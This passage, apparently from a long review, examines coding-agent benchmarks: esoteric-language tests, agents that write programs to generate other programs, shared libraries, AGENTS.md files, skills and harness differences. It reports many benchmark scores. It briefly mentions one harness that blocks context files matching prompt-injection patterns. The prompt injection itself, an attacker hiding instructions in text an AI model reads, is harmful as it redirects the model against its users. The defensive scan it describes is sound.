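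Giving the models more tries did not help much. In a separate experiment with eight tries per problem, every frontier model still scored 0% in three of the five languages. The table shows at least one success in three languages with the manual alone and a single try, so for at least one of those languages, the few successes did not recur in the second experiment. This suggests that a score based on one or two solved problems is unstable.

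Programs failed in different ways depending on the language. In Brainfuck, most of the failed programs ran but gave the wrong output, and only 12% to 20% did not compile. In Unlambda, 88% to 95% did not compile, and in Whitespace none compiled. In terms of the earlier formula, the models seem to have known or learned most of Brainfuck's very small grammar but had trouble building correct programs from it. In Unlambda and Whitespace they did not get as far as that second step, so those scores contain hardly any information about problem-solving skill.

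### Whether the added examples helped

Sharma and Chopra report an average lift of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). If examples made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this large about half the time.

The published table gives a smaller average lift of 0.25 points, with solved problems rising from 26 to 31 out of 2,000 across all models and languages. The average of 0.8 may include runs that the table leaves out. The March version reports the mean of three runs per condition, but every entry in the table corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, which would be unlikely for such means. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion about significance. An exact version of the same test (a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which weighs gains against losses by size) gives p = 0.78 for the table's 25 pairs of scores.

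The whole net gain comes from OpenAI's model on Befunge-98. GPT-5.2 solved 2 problems (2.5%) in March, and GPT-5.4, which replaced it in the revision, solved 7 (8.8%). Among the other 24 combinations of model and language, four gained one problem, four lost one, and the rest did not change.

That result also changed the ranking, since OpenAI's larger model was three problems behind o4-mini before the examples and one problem ahead after them. The counts are too small to show that the larger model learns better from examples. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) overlap, running from 0.7% to 8.7% for 2 solved problems out of 80 and from 4.3% to 17.0% for 7 out of 80. Comparing the two conditions problem by problem is more sensitive, but even if the model gained five problems and lost none, the exact p-value would be 0.06, before accounting for this being the largest of 25 changes.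 Three of the seven solutions could also be copies, since the Befunge-98 examples solve three of the benchmark's problems.

With the examples added, the lead over o4-mini is one problem. The widest gap in the table is on Befunge-98 with examples, where OpenAI's model solved 7 problems and Qwen3-235B solved none. Taken alone, this gap would be fairly hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.02), but it is the widest of 100 possible comparisons between two models.

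Sharma and Chopra infer from the lack of improvement that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training rather than teach it anything new. This may be true, and it would fit the larger gains from examples in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, where two of the languages are close to Python. But the EsoLang-Bench data are weak support for it. In 20 of the 25 combinations, a model with three added examples solved fewer than three problems. If the examples were benchmark problems, most models failed even to reproduce solutions that were in the prompt. Copying requires no learning, so this failure would suggest a fault in how the models handled the prompt or formatted their answers rather than an inability to learn.

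### The argument for a capability ceiling

Sharma and Chopra's main inference is that the models must fail because they cannot apply programming skill in a language outside their training. They reason that the models can solve the problems, since they do so in Python, and that they have all the information they need, as the designers' check of the manuals showed. The March version describes the sharp drop above the Easy tier as a sign of "fundamental limitations".

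An obvious objection is that these languages are simply hard. A person who could write any of the 80 programs in Python might also fail to write them in Brainfuck on the first try. In an appendix to the revision, Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not reduce the scores of frontier models to single digits, and they offer four kinds of evidence:

- AI systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and later reached the gold-medal standard.
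- AI systems have made new discoveries, including the first improvement in 56 years on a known method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.
- Models still do well in Rust and other ordinary languages that have less public code than Python.
- On a test of recognizing convex functions, scores fell gradually as the expressions became more deeply nested, from about 1.0 at depth 2 to about 0.2 at depth 100. EsoLang-Bench scores instead drop straight to zero above the Easy tier.

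The first two points show that models can solve problems that are hard for people, but under conditions very different from those in EsoLang-Bench. AlphaEvolve, which found the matrix method, generates many candidate programs, runs them and builds on the best. In the benchmark's basic condition, a model writes one program and never runs it. Rust is also a weak comparison because it has variables, functions and a command for printing numbers, all of which Brainfuck lacks. The two languages differ in both difficulty and the amount of public code, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each.

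The sudden drop to zero in the fourth point does not require a sudden limit in ability. Suppose that model A gets each step of a program right 97% of the time and model B 99% of the time, and that one wrong step ruins the program. For a program of 20 steps, A succeeds 54% of the time and B 82%. For a program of 500 steps, A almost never succeeds and B succeeds 0.7% of the time. A task that takes a few lines of Python can take hundreds of commands in Brainfuck, and EsoLang-Bench gives no credit for a program that is nearly right, so both models would probably score zero despite being very reliable at each step.

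Giagnorio and colleagues' work on Gleam is better evidence for Sharma and Chopra's view. Further training raised one model's score on the same problems by more than 25 points, so exposure matters a great deal in an ordinary language. That result doesn't show how much of the failure in Brainfuck comes from lack of exposure, because nobody in that study trained a model on Brainfuck.

Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they cannot see what the models trained on, and they write that establishing the cause would take a controlled experiment with a synthetic language. Researchers would invent several small languages with equally complex grammars, train models on different amounts of code in each, and test every model with the manual in the prompt. If scores rose with the amount of training, exposure would be the cause. Researchers could measure the effect of difficulty with a second set of languages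 that differ in complexity but receive equal training.

### The floor effect in Whitespace

The Whitespace results are the clearest example of scores too low to settle whether shared documentation isolates capability gaps. Every model scored 0% with and without the added examples, so the benchmark measured no improvement from the examples and no gap between models.

The March version suggested that tokenization might be the cause, because some tokenizers merge or remove blank characters. For the revision, Sharma and Chopra checked this and found that current tokenizers preserve a correct Whitespace program exactly. They also tried prompts that explicitly demanded only spaces, tabs and line breaks, but the models still wrote visible text. In one case, GPT-5.4 began with code-formatting marks and an English sentence, and the interpreter rejected the program at the first visible character.

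That rejection depends partly on the harness. Whitespace by definition ignores visible characters, so ordinary text can contain a program. An interpreter that ignored those characters might still have failed GPT-5.4's answer, since it would have read the spaces in the English sentence as commands. Still, a score of 0% does not distinguish a failure to follow the required format from a failure to reason about the problem. The 0.0% for Mistral Medium 3.5 in C# on DevBench raised the same doubt.

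In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents tools and a way to run their code. Scores on the same Whitespace problems then ranged from 31% for Kimi K2.5 to 100% for GPT-5.4 and two other agents, so 0% was not the limit of what the models could do. But using tools well is a separate ability, and these scores do not show how far apart the models would be without tools.

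A drop from 80 solved problems in Python to 7 or fewer in every esoteric language is far too large to be chance. It is good evidence that these models wrote the esoteric languages badly when they had only a manual and one attempt, and the evidence is stronger because every model had the same adequate manual. The scores are much weaker evidence of how the models compare with each other, because nearly all of the differences between them are only a few problems.

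Sharma and Chopra planned to refresh the benchmark on November 1, 2026, and every six months after that. Each refresh would add at least 40 new problems that stay private, possibly add another language, and rerun every model. As of early December, no results from the first refresh appear to be public. Keeping the new problems private would protect the benchmark from contamination. But the new problems alone would not raise the very low scores of models without tools, because the plan is to draw them from the same range of difficulty.

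## The same languages tested with tools and shared helper code

EsoLang-Bench's basic condition did not let models run their drafts and fix errors, as a programmer writing Brainfuck normally would. A June 2026 agent study by Sharma and colleagues used the same problems but gave models an interpreter, a file workspace and several attempts, and the gaps between models became very large. Three of the models also received identical written advice and then identical helper code, so the study directly tests the effect of giving models equal context.

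### Six agents with an interpreter

The study tested agents, each of which combines a model with a harness for editing files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 ran in its Claude Code harness, and Kimi K2.5 ran in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, which has the same name as the company's 2021 model. GPT-5.4 ran at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and GPT-5.4 mini at medium, so the two OpenAI agents differ in reasoning effort as well as size.

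Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in one long session, from the easiest tier to the hardest. It could run programs as often as it liked on inputs it made up, and it could submit up to three programs per problem. A problem counted as solved only if one submission passed all six hidden tests. After a failed submission, the agent did not see the test inputs or the expected outputs. It could not return to a problem later, but its files stayed in the workspace, so it could reuse code from earlier problems. Sharma and colleagues left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

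The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved in its first session.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
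| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

The six models' averages span 88.4 points, but their published scores on SWE-bench Verified span only 6.6 points, with Kimi K2.5 ranking above both Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Sharma and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in familiar languages compress differences in capability.

That may be right, but a wider spread is not necessarily more accurate. Many of the 80 problems require reading and printing whole numbers, which is difficult in Brainfuck. An agent that writes a working number-printing routine can reuse it for the rest of the session, while an agent that never does will fail most of those problems. A lead of 75 problems may therefore come from a few early successes.

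### The same two models with and without tools

GPT-5.4 xhigh and Kimi K2.5 appear in both studies. On Brainfuck with the manual alone, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved two problems and Kimi K2.5 solved none, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. With tools, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79 and Kimi K2.5 solved four, a gap of 93.8 points. On Befunge-98, each solved two problems with the manual alone, and the gap with tools was again 93.8 points.

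It is uncertain whether both studies tested exactly the same models. Besides the doubts about the manual-only scores, Sharma and colleagues list Kimi K2.5 under the identifier `kimi-k2-thinking`, which is the name of an earlier model. A mix-up between neighboring versions is unlikely to account for a change of more than 90 points, but several other things changed along with the tools:

- **Harness:** The agents could run programs in the target language and in ordinary languages such as Python.
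- **Session:** The agents kept their files and notes from one problem to the next. The earlier study posed each problem separately.
- **Attempts:** The agents had three submissions and unlimited trial runs, compared with one answer in the basic condition.
- **Length:** A limit of 32,000 tokens applied to each turn of an agent's session, while in the earlier study it applied to each response.
- **Settings:** Each harness used its own default temperature. The earlier study used the same temperature for every model.
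- **Documentation:** The agents received a different text about each language.

An appendix to the agent study reproduces these texts. Every agent got the same short reference card for a given language, along with the rules of the test. The Brainfuck card lists the eight commands and gives short patterns for clearing, copying and adding cells. It also warns that input arrives as character codes and calls this the most common source of errors. The earlier manual's list of pitfalls doesn't include this warning, but the manual has four complete programs, while the card has none.

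The Befunge-98 card includes a line of code that prints "Hello World!", which completely solves the first problem, even though Sharma and colleagues describe the prompts as free of solved examples. This affects at most one problem and helps every agent equally.

The rules of two languages also seem to have changed. According to the agents' Shakespeare card, the line "You are 72." is invalid, but a sample solution by Sharma and Chopra uses it. According to the Whitespace card, the interpreter ignores visible characters, whereas the earlier interpreter rejected them. Brainfuck and Befunge-98 therefore allow a cleaner comparison.

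Other conditions in the two studies help to narrow down which change mattered most. The table shows Brainfuck problems solved out of 80.

| Condition | GPT-5.4 xhigh | Kimi K2.5 | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, one program | 2 | 0 | Write a correct program without running it |
| Manual, eight separate tries | 3 | 2 | The same, with more chances to succeed |
| Manual, up to five revisions | 5 | 0 | Correct a program using test results |
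| Agent that must write Brainfuck directly | 29 | not tested | Test and repair a program over many runs |
| Agent without that restriction | 79 | 4 | Build tools that produce the program |

Extra attempts and a few rounds of feedback made little difference. In the revision condition, the model received the input, expected output and actual output of all six tests, which is more than the agents received after a submission. The biggest increase came when GPT-5.4 xhigh could generate Brainfuck with code written in another language. These rows combine results from two studies, so the smaller differences between them are not reliable.

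Some agents did poorly even with an interpreter. According to the EsoLang-Bench website, an earlier version of Codex scored 13.8% on Brainfuck with an interpreter, or about 11 problems. Kimi K2.5 solved only four with unlimited runs. The small gap under the manual-only test was accurate, since both models were very bad at writing Brainfuck without running it, but it gave almost no indication of which model could get a Brainfuck program to work.

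### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents rarely wrote long Brainfuck programs by hand. They used metaprogramming, which in this study means writing a program in a familiar language whose output is a program in the target language. A very small example in Python is

`print("+" * 72 + ".")`

This prints a Brainfuck program made of 72 plus signs and a full stop. That program prints the letter H, whose character code is 72.

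The method becomes more useful as programs get longer. Brainfuck has no names for its memory cells, so a programmer has to remember what each cell holds and where the pointer is. A Python generator can keep track of both. If the pointer is at cell 2 and the next step needs cell 7, a helper function writes `>>>>>`. Other helpers can copy a cell, compare two values or print a number, and the agent can combine them without thinking about individual symbols.

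Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and Opus's handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. Opus then wrote a Python library that stored each decimal digit of a number in its own cell, so that large numbers would fit. The library produced a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters that passed all six tests, and Opus kept using the library for later problems. The prompt did not suggest this strategy. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus decided to write a program to generate the Brainfuck code as soon as it read the same problem.

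To find out how much the strategy mattered, Sharma and colleagues ran the two strongest agents again and required them to write the target language directly. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Both also lost heavily on Befunge-98. The choice of generator language mattered much less:

| Brainfuck problems solved | Python | JavaScript | Rust | Direct writing only |
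|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

The ban on Python generators also cut GPT-5.4 xhigh's lead over the other agent from 15 problems to 2. Both agents still solved about a third of the problems under the ban, so a floor effect cannot explain the near-tie. Most of GPT-5.4 xhigh's lead on Brainfuck seems to come from building and using generators better, since the two agents seem to write Brainfuck itself about equally well.

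To enforce the ban on generators, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line, which the agents could also have used to run a batch of tests or check a calculation. Losing those abilities may explain some of the drop. Still, the logs support the main explanation. In one run where Opus could make up to 30 interpreter calls per problem, it solved 13 Brainfuck problems from the hardest tier, all of them with generators.

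The evidence on Whitespace is contradictory. Sharma and colleagues write on the study's web page that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents already solve these without a generator. But the paper's appendix says Opus built an 84-line generator for Whitespace before its first problem, and that Whitespace programs must come from a generator because ordinary editing tools often corrupt them. If the appendix is right, part of the rise from 0% on Whitespace came from agents no longer having to type invisible characters. That would fit the earlier suspicion that the 0% scores were partly due to failures to follow the required format.

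An agent that scores well through metaprogramming has shown that it can understand a language's rules and build a translator for them, though not that it can write the language unaided. The difference matters little to someone who just needs a working program, but it matters for Sharma and Chopra's claims about reasoning in an unfamiliar language, because an agent with a generator does much of its reasoning in Python.

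### Identical advice and identical code

The weaker agents might have failed because they didn't think to use a generator, or because they couldn't build a working one. Sharma and colleagues tested these explanations by giving Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini two kinds of help.

The text condition added written advice, with no code, drawn from Opus 4.6's successful session. For Brainfuck, the advice was to "Treat Python as a compiler, not a scratchpad", store numbers as decimal digits, and test with zero, negative numbers and large values. It also described which helper functions to write. If a test failed, the agent was to fix the generator rather than the generated code.

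The library condition kept this advice and added files that the agent could copy and edit. For Brainfuck, the files were a set of helper functions from Opus's work, a simpler builder from GPT-5.4 xhigh's work, and notes by Opus on common mistakes. For Befunge-98, the library was a small simulator for testing programs. Neither library contained a solution to any benchmark problem.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | Advice | Advice and library |
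|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Written advice changed no score by more than four problems, which suggests that lacking the idea was not the agents' main problem. The advice mistakenly refers to a single hidden submission, although the agents were supposed to have three. If that made them use fewer submissions, it could have hidden a small benefit from the advice. The comparison between the advice and library conditions is safer because both included the same text.

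On Brainfuck, the library raised Sonnet's score by 52 problems, GPT-5.4 mini's by 45 and Haiku's by 4, compared with advice alone. Sonnet led Haiku by 8 problems without help and by 57 when both had the same library in their workspaces.

In the same experiment, the library also made one gap much smaller. On Befunge-98, Sonnet led GPT-5.4 mini by 53 problems without help and by 14 with the library. Shared code widened the gap between Sonnet and Haiku on Brainfuck, so its effect depends on which agents and language a researcher compares.

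Unequal knowledge of the language probably doesn't explain the Brainfuck results. Every agent already had a card with all eight commands, and the library added no new facts about what the commands do. It supplied working parts that are hard to build and debug. Sonnet, which had failed to build those parts itself, could use them to solve most of the problems, but Haiku could not. Sharma and colleagues describe a common failure in the runs with help, in which a weaker agent accepts the strategy and writes a generator, but the generator produces faulty code or the agent patches its output by hand.

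Sonnet's two scores therefore measure different abilities. Without help, an agent has to work out a strategy and build the tools for it, while with the library it has to understand someone else's tools and combine them correctly. The 57-problem gap is a fair estimate of how much Sonnet and Haiku differ at using the library. It shouldn't be treated as a corrected version of the 8-problem gap, because the library changed the task.

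The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The agents could already run Befunge-98 programs without limit, yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 49 more problems with a simulator than with advice alone. The agent may have learned the language's exact behavior by reading the simulator's code, or the simulator may have made it easier to run many tests from a script. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

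With the library, Sonnet solved 64 Brainfuck problems, the same number as Opus. But Opus started its session without the library and had to build its own tools as it went. Sharma and colleagues report no result for Opus with the library, so the tie does not compare the two models with equal context. The Befunge-98 scores have the same problem, since Sonnet scored 78 with the library and Opus scored 64 without it.

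Giving Opus the library might also be an unusual test, since most of the code came from Opus's own work. The library might suit Opus's way of programming better than the other agents', or it might add little to what Opus builds anyway. GPT-5.4 mini's large gains show that the code was useful outside the Claude family, but a library written by an independent programmer would be more neutral for ranking all six agents.

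### Equal limits on runs and tokens

Testers can also give every agent the same limit on interpreter calls. Sharma and colleagues set the limit at 3, 5, 15 or 30 calls per problem and compared the results with unlimited calls. Opus improved on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet improved only on Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero on both languages at every limit.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the call limit, even when the limit is the same for every agent. The test mostly measures how often an agent gets a program right early on when calls are few, but with many calls it also measures how well the agent uses what it learns from each run. In an even stricter version, agents had three trial runs and one submission per problem, and all the scores were lower, but the agents ranked in much the same order.

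Stronger agents might also do better because they write more. To check this, the researchers counted output tokens, including hidden reasoning, for the three Claude agents on the first 20 problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Opus solved all 20 in each language with fewer tokens than Sonnet, using about half as many on Befunge-98. Once Opus had a working library, each new problem took less effort. Its lead over Sonnet on these problems therefore did not come from using more tokens, although the comparison covers only the easiest tier and leaves out the OpenAI agents and Kimi.

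### The harness and repeat sessions

The agents did not all use the same harness, which could account for some of the gaps. Sharma and colleagues reran the two strongest agents in OpenCode, the harness that Kimi K2.5 used.

| Agent and language | Own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Brainfuck | 64 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh, Brainfuck | 79 | 77 |
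| GPT-5.4 xhigh, Befunge-98 | 80 | 78 |

When both models run in OpenCode, GPT-5.4 xhigh leads Kimi K2.5 by 73 problems on Brainfuck, compared with 75 in the main results, so the harness explains very little of that gap. The harness also can't explain differences among the three Claude models, which all ran in Claude Code. The OpenCode check did not cover the weaker agents, which might depend more on a harness that suits them.

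Luck also seems to have played a small part. Each agent ran three times on each language, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two in any of the 24 combinations. These repeats are more informative than the published 95% confidence intervals, which treat the 80 problems as independent. One working routine can determine the outcome of many problems, so those intervals could be too narrow. The repeats don't show whether the results would hold for a different set of problems.

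### What the agents may have seen in training

Sharma and colleagues claim that public code in the four languages is very rare. In one large collection, they found about one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. The ratio was about one in a million for Befunge-98 and Whitespace, and one in ten million for Shakespeare. The researchers cannot inspect the training data of the strongest models, and they do not claim that the languages were new to the agents.

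Rarity does not predict the agents' scores well. Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages, but five of the six agents scored lowest on it or tied for their lowest. All six did at least as well on Whitespace as on any other language. Sharma and Chopra had considered the 0% scores on Whitespace consistent with a lack of training data. Tools raised GPT-5.4 xhigh's score to 100% without further training, so an interpreter and a script could make up for whatever it lacked.

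Contamination by the benchmark's own problems is also an unlikely explanation. Sharma and Chopra published the tests with the dataset, so the tests are hidden only during a session. But Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 all came out between January and early March 2026, and the benchmark's paper appeared in March, too late to have been in most of their training data.

Exposure to the strategy is harder to rule out. Hobbyists have written many programs that generate Brainfuck, and a model may have read some of them in training. The advice experiment suggests that knowing about the strategy would not have been enough for the weaker agents. But a model that had seen many working generators would have had an advantage in building one, and a shared reference card would not have removed that advantage.

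## Written guidance for deployed coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents at work also give them shared text, though usually to get better code rather than to compare models. A context file, typically named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a project's repository (its folder of code) and describes the project's layout, tools and conventions. A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of job, sometimes with scripts or worked examples, which an agent can open when that job comes up. Some companies also publish guidelines on using their platform, written for any model. Tests with and without such guidance show its effect in ordinary use, where models, harnesses and documents often differ at once.

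### Repository files

More than 60,000 public repositories contain a context file. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They used 300 repair tasks from popular Python projects (SWE-bench Lite) and built CTXBench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed a context file. Each agent tried each task once without a file and once with a file it had generated using its harness's recommended command. On CTXBench, each agent also tried each task once with the developers' file, the only condition in which every agent received the same file.

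The table shows the percentage of CTXBench tasks that each agent solved.

| Model and harness | No file | Agent's own file | Developers' file | Lift from developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 7.9 |

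With the developers' file, the gap between the best and worst agents shrank from 27.5 points to 16.7. The margin of error on that change is about 16 points if the four scores are independent, so chance could explain it. The only two models that shared a harness, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini, stayed about as far apart as before (10.9 points without the file and 12.3 with it). The developers' file raised the average score by 2.4 points, while self-generated files slightly lowered it on both sets of tasks. None of these changes in the average was statistically significant.

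Agents' costs rose by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench with the files they had generated, and by about 19% with the developers' files. The agents ran more tests and read more code, often because they were following the file's instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents were therefore using the files, so the small improvement can't be explained by their ignoring the text.

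A more likely reason is that the files repeat what an agent can find elsewhere in the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting all other documentation and rerunning three of the agents. Self-generated files then improved results by 2.7% on average. Giving every agent the same context file may therefore have little effect on benchmark results, because agents without the file can already look up most of its contents.

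### Skills

Expert-written skills had a much larger effect. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, including 16 software engineering tasks. Each combination tried every task three times without skills and three times with them, and a program checked the results. The tasks never named the relevant skill, so the agent had to find it.

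In one task, agents had to identify which measuring stations in a set of US streamflow data are at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised a statistical method and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. The skill named the method that the US Geological Survey uses and gave the necessary function calls, and the success rate rose to 68.5%.

Across all tasks, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Fifteen models ran in the same harness, OpenHands, which makes their scores easier to compare:

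| Model in OpenHands | No skills | Skills | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
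| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | 17.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The gap between the best and worst models grew from 35.5 points to 47.2, but only because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained so little. Among the other 14 models, the gap barely changed, from 33.4 points to 32.4. The ranking between the top and bottom models changed considerably. Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM 5.1 by 13 points without skills and trailed it by 4.3 with them. That shift exceeds the margin of error, which is about 12 points if all runs are independent, although it is one of the largest shifts among the 105 possible pairs.

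The average gain from skills is probably higher than most users would see, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and took their skills from the best quarter of those available. This selection helps explain why skills improved results so much more than context files did. Even with this selection, skills added only 11.6 points in software engineering, compared with 28.8 in natural science. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain less in fields their training already covers well. The five tasks with the longest skill documents gained just 0.7 points, so longer guidance was not better. Skills did not make any family of models materially slower.

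Lifts from different versions of SkillsBench are not comparable. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), only 79 of the 87 current tasks come from an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have new instructions, skills or environments.

### Guidelines from Convex and Next.js

Convex sells a database platform for web applications and publishes a leaderboard of how well models write code for it. The company has an interest in the outcome, because customers who rely on AI are more likely to choose a platform that models can use. It also wrote the tests and the guidelines.

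An early post by Hunt, in *Convex Evals*, reports that the guidelines raised success rates by about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Hunt built them by looking at failed tests and adding rules until the models passed. For example, models kept leaving out `"use node";` in files that required it, so Hunt added a rule to include it. Gains on those same tests may overstate how much the rules help with new code. New rules usually improved Claude's answers at once, but a rule that helped GPT-4o in one respect often hurt it in another. Writing guidelines this way is close to prompt tuning, and the guidelines may favor the models Hunt tested while writing them.

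In *Does AI still need Convex guidelines?*, Cann later tested newer models with and without the guidelines, which had grown to about 6,000 tokens. Models had one attempt to give a complete answer to each of the 66 tests. Without the guidelines, Claude Opus scored about 6% lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2.7% lower, while older and smaller models generally lost more. Models that did well with the guidelines also tended to do well without them.

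Shared guidelines thus seem to narrow the gap between strong and weak models on this platform. Part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since many top models regularly score above 90% with the guidelines. Cann also warns that some models had only a few runs. Convex's *LLM Leaderboard* has since added a condition that gives models web search but no guidelines, which tests whether they can find the documentation themselves.

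The web framework Next.js publishes a similar comparison, and its makers have a similar interest. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) covers 12 agents on 21 tasks, with and without an AGENTS.md file that gives access to the framework's documentation. Every agent improved:

| Model and harness | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 67% | 100% |
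| GPT-5.2 Codex, Codex | 52% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenCode | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenCode | 19% | 52% |

With the documentation, GPT-5.3 Codex's 19-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 disappeared, but both agents reached the maximum score of 100%. GPT-5.2 Codex and MiniMax M2.7 had equal scores without the documentation and were 24 points, or five tasks, apart with it. They ran in different harnesses, so either the model or the harness could explain why one agent gained more. According to a note on the page, the last column shows "additional evals that passed" with the documentation. If that means the column also counts every task passed without the documentation, no agent's reported score could have fallen.

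### What the agent reads

When a tester pastes a manual into a single prompt, every model receives all of it. An agent's harness decides which files the model sees, at what point and for how long. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, documents how much the rules differ:

- Gemini CLI merges context files from three different places and adds files from subfolders as the agent works.
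- Hermes looks for several file names in a fixed order and uses only the first one it finds. It blocks the whole file if a scan finds patterns typical of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text.
- OpenCode adds a subfolder's AGENTS.md only after the agent reads a file in that part of the project.

A repository with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md gives different agents different instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues avoided this by storing the same text under the filename each harness expects. Even then, GPT-5.1 mini spent steps searching for and rereading the file, which the harness had already put in the prompt. Qwen Code compressed its chat history once the context was 60% full, which could shorten earlier material.

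The agent also has to decide to open skills. Li and colleagues had each of three agents write skills for a task, then gave only those skills to a fresh session of the same agent. Success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they audited, the agent never looked at the skills, though agents usually found the ones written by experts. Cann cites a test by Vercel, the company behind Next.js, in which a short documentation index that was always in the prompt worked better than skills the model had to choose to open.

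Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how agents received written guidance. Khatri removed AGENTS.md from each repository, then either put its full text in the prompt or gave the agent a hint about pages it could look up. The two methods offered the same text for only one repository, because the pages for the others came from a broader, automatically generated wiki. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which sorts the evidence for common practices by strength, lists both this study and the one by Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting results.

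SkillsBench gives a cleaner view of the harness's part, because three of its models used the same skills in two harnesses.

| Model | Harness | No skills | Skills | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
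| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |

Each model gained 4 to 7 points more in its developer's harness. With skills, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 5.3 points when each used its own harness and by 14.2 when both used OpenHands.

### One model in several harnesses

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks in a command-line environment. Its designers built a simple harness, Terminus, to test any model without favoring one. Version 2.1 of the benchmark lists scores for six models, each in both its developer's harness and Terminus 2, with margins of 2 to 3 points on each score.

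| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
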